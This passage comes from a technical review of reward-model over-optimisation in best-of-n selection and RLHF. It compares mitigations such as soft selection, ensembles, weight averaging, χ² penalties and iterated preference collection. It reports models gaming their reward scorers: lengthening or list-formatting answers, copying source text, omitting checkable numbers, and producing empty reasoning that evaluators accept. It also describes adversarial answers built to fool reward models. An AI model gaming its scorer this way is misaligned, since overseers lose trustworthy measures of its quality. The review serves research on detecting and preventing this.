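*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's probability is proportional to exp(β × score), so a larger β means stronger selection, the opposite of its effect in the χ² rule. At β = 0 every sample is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed β and very many samples, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the one with the highest average score for its KL divergence, which is also the ideal solution to the RLHF objective.

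All these rules limit how much more probable an answer can become. The next table compares them at a limit of 16, assuming the scores have first been converted to percentiles. Except for best-of-n, the figures are for very large samples.

| Rule | Setting | Win rate by proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| Soft best-of-n | β = 16 | 93.8% | 1.77 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 1/128 | 95.8% | 2.27 |
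| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 16 | 96.9% | 2.77 |

With any of these settings, the defect that affects 0.1% of answers appears in about 1.6% of the results. The last rule gets the highest proxy score at that defect rate, but it moves further from the reference model in KL, and best-of-42 has the same KL and a proxy win rate of 97.7%. The table also shows that extra samples become harmless because they stop having much effect. Random choice from the top sixteenth is identical to best-of-16 when N is 16, and further samples can never raise its proxy win rate by more than three points.

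*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares regret bounds for soft and ordinary best-of-n. The ordinary bound depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer. The soft bound depends on an average of the errors, but adds a term that shrinks as β grows. Softening therefore gives the better bound only if the scorer is poor enough that averaging its errors lowers the bound by more than the added term raises it. With a perfect scorer, ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

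Their best-of-n bound does not grow with N, unlike the one from Huang and colleagues, because it assumes the scorer's largest error for every N. If the scorer is wrong by a full point on one answer in 10,000, the bound is useless even for two samples.

One test of soft selection used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a language model judged how harmless the chosen answer was. With a strong reward model, ArmoRM, selection raised harmlessness from 0.5 to above 0.8. With a weaker reward model, harmlessness under best-of-n declined at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But all the results with the weaker model were within a few hundredths of 0.5, so soft selection mostly prevented a small loss.

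Soft selection also had a limited benefit in a test outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates and a score that combined safety and task success. Across 60 cases, no single β was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection a modest remedy.

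### Setting the strength from true scores

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the strength of selection. A developer first collects answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores may come from a more expensive reward model or judge. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles and estimates how average true quality would change if selection were slightly stronger. It then looks for the selection strength at which that change is zero.

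In soft best-of-n, stronger selection helps as long as the higher-ranked answers among those selected still tend to be better. It stops helping when percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the selected answers. The method for finding this point can also tune n in ordinary best-of-n, or the average number of samples in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of answers each time. If percentiles serve as scores, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest that any rule could have for the same average score.

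Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on the artificial scorer described earlier, with its errors confined to the top 5% of answers. With about 50 samples or more, soft selection with a tuned β gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger gold model, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. When the gold model's score under best-of-n rose and then fell as samples were added, tuned soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. The best β was zero, which means not selecting at all, when the proxy always disagreed with the gold model.

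The method inherits any mistakes in its true scores, and it can settle on the wrong setting if quality turns more than once.

### Penalising unusual answers

Other methods correct the scores and then return the highest-scoring answer. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus for an answer's average similarity to the other samples. An answer unlike anything else in the batch then needs a much higher reward score to win. On two collections of chat prompts, this method outperformed both ordinary best-of-n and selection by similarity alone. The developer has to choose a similarity measure and the size of the bonus, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, reaching about half a million for a thousand samples.

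*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) also describes a version that uses KL divergence. The divergence of a policy that always returns one answer is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so this version lowers the scores of improbable answers. It needs no pairwise comparisons, but long answers are nearly always less probable than short ones, so it penalises length as well as strangeness.

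A reward model can judge an unusual answer correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the χ² rule also blocks better answers because it treats all departures from the reference model alike. Their method, caution, tries to detect answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model itself. It uses the internal features of a single reward model, whereas other methods compare several models.

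Before any selection, they train a small network to predict those features from ordinary answers by the language model. This needs prompts but no labels. The network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others, so its prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. At selection time, the corrected score is

reward score − λ × prediction error

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, the reward model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

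| Benchmark | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beat the best result of ordinary best-of-n, which Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule had seldom done. Performance with the combined score still fell 1.5 points from its peak by 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model favoured wrong answers so strongly that ignoring it worked best.

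The result depends on λ, the weight on the penalty, but is not very sensitive to its exact value. With both parts of the score on a common scale, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% at a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, a standard way to detect novelty, never exceeded 74.9%. A predictor that was too good also did worse, because it learned to reproduce even the features of unfamiliar answers.

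On a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first with the penalty. The long solution had ignored the required answer format, which Yu and colleagues think made it look unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting, which would matter less for open-ended writing.

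Familiarity is also a poor guide to quality when a model's ordinary answers are bad. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, answers with that mistake are familiar and go unpenalised, while a rare correct approach may lose points. The penalty also can't correct a scorer that overrates a common style of mediocre answer, because the predictor was trained on many examples of that style.

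## Do several reward models together resist over-optimisation?

An ensemble of reward models lets a developer check one model's high score against the others. Models trained separately on the same preferences should largely agree about good answers but make some different mistakes. If one model scores an answer very highly and the others do not, that score is probably a mistake. An ensemble is meant to show which high scores to distrust, whereas the pessimistic rules described earlier limit how much selection can rely on any one model.

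Similarly accurate reward models often disagree about which candidate is best. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within each group, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet two models built on different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 candidate summaries or chat answers more than half the time.

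### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k from k reward models into one:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case = min(r₁, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

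| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 4 | 6.00 | 4 | 3.67 |
| B | 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | 5 | 5.22 |

The mean picks A because of one very high score, and the other two rules pick B. B is the better choice if the 9 is a mistake, but the worse one if A is a brilliant answer that only the first model can recognise. The uncertainty-weighted rule switches to A when λ is below 0.15. Doubling every score would double the mean but quadruple the variance, so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may not suit another with a different scale.

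None of the rules helps with a mistake that all the models make. If all three gave a padded, empty answer a score of 8, every rule would rank it above A and B.

Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in each model's scores. These offsets do not affect which response has the highest mean score, but they can make the worst-case rule follow whichever model has the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

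### Large gains with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold model and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble usually had five members, which were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed that set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

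The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With 44-million-parameter proxies and correct labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels the gain was up to about 75%, although the paper's abstract gives 70% as the maximum. Quality never fell under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the largest n, where single models had already passed their peak, so they would be smaller against a single model with a well-chosen n.

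In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

The variance among the members' scores helps to explain why the mean did worse. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained against the mean, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. Training against the mean had therefore moved the model towards answers that some members scored too highly. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

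### Different pretraining, same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested where an ensemble's diversity should come from. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. This let them build ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs, and others whose five members shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

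Pretraining ensembles helped more than fine-tuning ensembles. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and mean scoring, a pretraining ensemble's chosen summary beat one from the reference model 90% of the time, judged by the scores of a larger T5 reward model. The rate was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. Whether an ensemble combined its scores by mean, median or a more cautious rule made little difference.

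Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. However, all the members of the pretraining ensembles still shared some mistakes, and the language models learned to exploit them:

- About half of the chat answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
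- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much more from the original posts. The longest sequence of characters they had in common, allowing for gaps, doubled.
- News summaries became shorter when the model trained for factual consistency.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which removed specific claims that could be wrong.

Some of these habits exaggerate a real tendency in the data. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and every member learned this. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data doesn't obviously explain why the members favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

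This also suggests why Coste and colleagues saw larger benefits. Different members are likely to fit randomly flipped labels differently because the flips have no consistent direction, whereas separate training runs will all learn a consistent human preference for length.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models normally runs all five on every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that use fewer resources, in which the members share one language model and differ only in their scoring layers or in small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. In one comparison it cites, ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers.

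Weight averaging merges the reward models into one, so only one model has to be run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and training settings, and then averaged each weight across them. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks normally ruins the result, but models that share their pretraining stay similar enough for it to work. The merged model is usually at least as accurate as the individual models are on average.

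In a simplified model, weight averaging also reduces the influence of uncommon mistakes more than score averaging does. Each training run has a probability p of learning to use some feature of an answer. Averaging many runs' scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A quirk that 20% of runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. Neither method reduces the influence of a feature that every run learns, even if it is a poor sign of quality.

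Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using a large language model to supply the preference labels and later to judge the results. A summariser trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Quality still collapsed eventually, and averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality.

Because of cost, they compared the method only with ordinary ensembles of two, so the results do not show that it beats an ensemble of five. The method also depends on shared pretraining, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

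### Learning which models to trust

The mean gives every member an equal say, even if one is much better than the rest. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead fit the weights to labelled examples. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) gives an answer the score

ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ω_m s_m

Each s is either a reward model's score or the log-probability that a language model assigns to the answer, and each ω is a weight. One of the language models writes the candidates. Sampling from it already favours answers to which it assigns high probability, so the method subtracts its log-probability once. The method then returns the top-scoring candidate, or picks one at random with a preference for higher scores, as soft best-of-n does. The weights need not add up to one and can be negative. In a test with an artificial reward model that was wrong more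 often than random guessing, that model's fitted weight became negative, so a high score from it counted against an answer.

Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models on the GSM8K maths problems. They fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested on the other 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200.

| Model writing the answers | One random answer | Best ordinary best-of-n | Pool with equal weights | Pool with fitted weights |
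|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Weighting the pool's members equally did worse than the best ordinary best-of-n when any of the three weaker models wrote the answers. Fitted weights did better than best-of-n by 1.4 to 3.4 points, a modest gain, though the baseline was whichever best-of-n scorer had worked best. Much of the gain probably comes from learning to rely on Phi-3.5, the strongest member, which got by far the largest weight when either of the two weakest models wrote the answers. Even then, the pool was less accurate than a single answer from Phi-3.5, because it could only choose among the weaker model's attempts.

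These results provide little evidence about resistance to strong optimisation. The scorers were language models rather than trained reward models, the largest search covered 200 answers, and every answer was either right or wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the experiments as narrow and call for tests with larger models and other tasks.

### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Disagreement between reward models can also help repair one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. They kept the answers with unusually large disagreement and paired each with an ordinary, above-average answer, labelled as the better one. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds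 of this process, the attack no longer worked.

The attack did work on three leading reward models of the time. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Human annotators judged the attacks successful in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

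Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on 8-billion-parameter reward models. Language models trained against the repaired version kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with ensembles that used the mean or the mean minus the standard deviation. The repair made less difference to the best quality reached. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

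Their experiments also show a weakness of uncertainty-weighted scoring. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality, as measured by a gold model, among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attack answers (−0.70). Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalising small disagreements mostly adds noise. The attack also misses answers that both models overrate, because it searches for answers on which they differ.

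### What agreement cannot show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of this many independent models:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and no number of models can be equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality best-of-n can lose through scoring errors when those errors don't have heavy tails. At the same correlation, the bound for five models at 1,000 samples equals the bound for one model at about 63 samples. An unlimited number of models would only lower that figure to about 32.

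Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that adding reward models from the same training process brings the result closer to what their long-run average would produce, so any bias in that average remains.

A bias that all the reward models share cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every model scores confident-sounding answers two points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were two points better and the models were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can separate the two cases without outside evidence or further assumptions. The variance among the models' scores for an answer doesn't help, because adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged.

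Using models from different families does not remove the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K using four evaluators, which were language models from different families and included the model being trained. Each evaluator gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the log-probabilities. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

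Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and largely prevented the collapse by showing it some correct answers. Accuracy fell only slightly when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts, and it stayed stable at 10%.

If a developer measures an ensemble against a single stronger judge, that judge's independent errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge, can correct for this. A reference that shares the ensemble's mistakes hides them. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the language model PaLM 2, which had not seen the ensembles' preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 reward model trained on those data.

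## Does training against the score go wrong in the same way?

Training against a reward model produces the same rise and fall in true quality as best-of-n, but it can amplify a scoring mistake much more. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable, while training has no such limit. The model trains on samples from its own latest version, so once an update makes a rare answer slightly more common, the next batch contains more copies of it to reward. Sampling from the latest version is one reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as a central concern in RLHF.

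In the earlier example, a defect appears in one answer in 1,000, and the reward model ranks defective answers first. Best-of-16 returns a defective answer 1.6% of the time. Now suppose defective answers score one point higher than all the others, which score the same. A model that solved the RLHF objective exactly would give a defective answer 13% of the time with β = 0.2, and 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

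A habit learned in training can also carry over to new prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are an example. Good habits spread in the same way, so training can make a rare but better approach routine. The model then needs only one sample per answer.

### What a KL penalty does

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty weights and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve, and a larger penalty only made a run settle at a lower divergence. They compare the penalty to early stopping, since a developer could get the same gold score by training without it and stopping at the same divergence.

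The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that whether the penalty helps may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the model from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

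If a penalty works like early stopping, it can keep the true reward from falling after its peak but cannot raise that peak. The developer still has to find the right penalty strength, and the heavy-tailed examples in *Catastrophic Goodhart* show that even a very small KL divergence does not guarantee an improvement.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO trains directly on preference pairs, but it over-optimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared it with IPO and SLiC, two similar methods with different loss functions, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset.

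With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small enough to let the model move far from its starting point, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. This figure is rough because the runs had only a few checkpoints. The researchers saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, and a different preference dataset.

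The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues had found that the language model's size made little difference, but they used a separate reward model. Under DPO the language model also supplies the implied score, so a larger language model is in effect a larger reward model too.

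IPO's advantage may come from its loss function. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implied scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training always favours a wider gap. The IPO loss sets a fixed target for the gap and penalises any deviation from it. In the experiments, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but they are not enough to determine whether DPO follows the reinforcement-learning formula or the best-of-n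 formula.

Part of the problem is that very different models can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. The data compare these two answers twice, and each is preferred once. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. It could give each 50%, or it could give each 0.1% and put the remaining 99.8% on the third answer, which the data don't cover.

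Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can move probability to many answers outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, although the amounts varied between runs.

Models again exploited answer length, among other features, and the weaker models' implied scores correlated more strongly with length. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curves but did not prevent over-optimisation. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores on preference pairs during training had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics gave little warning of over-optimisation.

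### Why a χ² penalty gives a stronger guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to contain errors in a learned reward. They replace it with a mixture of KL and χ² divergence, the penalty behind the InferenceTimePessimism rule. Their method, χPO, changes one term of the DPO loss. If w is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, then its implied score, apart from a constant for the prompt, is

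DPO: β × log w

χPO: β × (w + log w)

For large increases in probability, the added w matters far more than the logarithm. Suppose an answer's implied score is one point higher than the score of an answer whose probability hasn't changed. With β = 0.05, DPO has to make the higher-scoring answer 485 million times as probable, while χPO has to make it only about 18 times as probable. As with selection, the largest possible increase grows exponentially with R/β under a KL penalty, where R is the range of the rewards, but only about in proportion to R/β under the mixed penalty.

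Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The table works through their example with 10,000 comparisons.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 99.9% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49.99% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.005% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
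| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.005% | 69% | 0.05% |

About one time in seven, neither rare answer appears in the 10,000 comparisons. The learner then has no data on which of the two is excellent and may guess wrong, as in the table. When it does, DPO gives most of the probability to the wrongly guessed answer. It even makes the decent answer less likely than before, although that answer won its comparisons with the common bad one. χPO makes the wrongly guessed answer about ten times as likely as before, but that answer is still very rare.

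DPO does much better here with a larger β, giving the decent answer 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Huang and colleagues need a more complicated example to show that DPO can fail at every β.

As in the InferenceTimePessimism rule, the χ² penalty works by limiting how large the reward model's average error can be. To come within ε of a comparison policy's average reward, χPO needs a number of comparisons that grows roughly as C/ε², where C is the coverage coefficient of that policy alone. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst coverage among all the policies the model could learn. χPO can therefore earn nearly as much reward as any policy the data cover well, and should never end up much worse than the reference model.

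The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a fixed true reward for each answer. It therefore covers mistakes from too little data, but it doesn't help if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer. The bound also contains the factor exp(2R), which is about 22,000 if rewards span five points. The best β again depends on the unknown C.

Another approach, described in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), is to look for the language model that performs best under an adversarially chosen reward. The practical version of the algorithm combines the DPO loss with an ordinary fine-tuning loss on example answers. Huang and colleagues prove that this combination can still over-optimise, because its guarantee against this requires a convexity condition that large language models do not meet.

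*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports success with a related method that restrains the model from moving beyond behaviour the data support. The test used an 8-billion-parameter gold model and a much smaller proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons. The gold score eventually fell under ordinary reinforcement learning and under training against the lowest score in an ensemble, but the proxy and gold scores both improved throughout the run with the new method.

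### Aiming for a target score

A developer could also stop rewarding increases in a score once those increases are no longer useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using a reward made of two scores. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity as a stand-in for true quality.

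Training on either score alone made quality rise and then fall. The researchers call the score at the peak its proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. They found this pair by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. They then trained the model to stay close to its starting point while reaching both targets, by maximising

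−KL + ξ₁ × (score₁ − target₁) + ξ₂ × (score₂ − target₂)

The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ change during training. If a score is below its target, its weight rises and training puts more emphasis on improving it. If the score overshoots, its weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Fixed weights would keep rewarding increases in both scores, however high they went.

This method reached higher quality than ordinary reinforcement learning with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that required each score to reach its target but let it go higher did nearly as well. The targets had to be fairly accurate, because quality levelled off sooner when they were 10% too low and the model over-optimised when they were 10% too high.

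The method still needs some measurements of true quality to find the targets, but it makes better use of them. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the targets during a single run, which saved a lot of computation. But the range of workable targets was small in this test, so the search may have started near a good pair. They did not test the method with human raters or with more than two scores.

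### Teaching a model to imitate best-of-n

Three methods from 2024, BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n, train a model to give in one sample the kind of answer that best-of-n would select. The repeated sampling then happens during training instead of each time the model is used. BoNBoN trains the model on the best and worst answers in each batch, while the other two train it to match the whole distribution of selected answers.

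Variational best-of-n brings the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution of best-of-n answers. If u is an answer's percentile in the proxy ranking, this is the same as maximising

average of (n − 1) × log u − KL(model ‖ reference model)

This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a new score based only on rank. The new score cannot exceed zero, so an answer with a very large reward scores no higher than any other answer at the top of the ranking.

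A good imitation inherits best-of-n's limit on KL divergence. Because of the n-fold cap,

KL(model ‖ reference model) ≤ log n + KL(model ‖ best-of-n)

If a model imitates best-of-16 with an error of 0.1 nats, it is at most 2.9 nats from the reference model. But a small imitation error does not guarantee that the model keeps best-of-n's limit on individual answers. If best-of-n would return an answer one time in a billion, the model could return it 1% of the time, and this would add only about 0.15 nats to the imitation error.

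Bounded drift does not prevent over-optimisation either. With the noisy scorer and rare defect from the earlier example, a model that perfectly imitated best-of-1,000 would be as bad as best-of-1,000. Sampling best-of-16 from that model would have the same effect as best-of-16,000, because taking the best of several winners is the same as taking the best of all the original candidates.

The iterative form of BOND uses this property. It imitates best-of-n for a small n, updates the model that supplies the samples, and repeats. Five exact rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each round is limited to log 4, or about 1.4 nats, but the total limit grows with every round.

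### Collecting new preferences between rounds

Developers can also update the reward model as the language model changes. In iterated RLHF, they collect preferences on the latest language model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and optimise the language model again. The new comparisons include answers that were unusual until the last round made them common, so the new reward model can learn to score them correctly.

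Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up the k rounds gives

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain over a single round is therefore β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the total gain is 1.23 points with one round, 2.61 with two, 3.42 with three and 4.00 with four. Each round after the second adds less than the one before. Refreshing the reward model does not change the α term, so any loss from random noise in the scores remains.

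The prediction cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. In the formula, the best total distance and the highest possible gain are both proportional to k, so the highest possible gain from a hundred rounds would be a hundred times that from one. Gao and colleagues expected their law to fail for very short rounds and left open how many rounds it would cover.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model. Their reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. In each round they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions. They varied how they combined the data, which reward model they used and where each new round of training started.

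The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round of training had restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also drifted apart again at high divergences, which is only partly visible in the averages.

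Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data as in the first, and more data would probably have helped even without new rounds. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first round's. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement must have come from using the newer model's answers.

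Combining old and new reward models was less useful. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights was no better overall than using only the newest one. With the 160-million-parameter models, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the data.

The results depended heavily on which weights each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's model, the model over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its answers had become less varied, which left less to select from. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

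These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' claim that each new round helps less than the one before, but they do not confirm the formula. Wolf and colleagues did not fit it to their data, and they gave every round the same number of training steps instead of dividing a fixed distance among the rounds. The derivation also assumes that each round builds on the previous one. In the experiments, the procedure that did this performed worst, and the most successful procedure discarded the previous model and kept only the preferences.

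## What happens when a model keeps revising its answer to please a judge?

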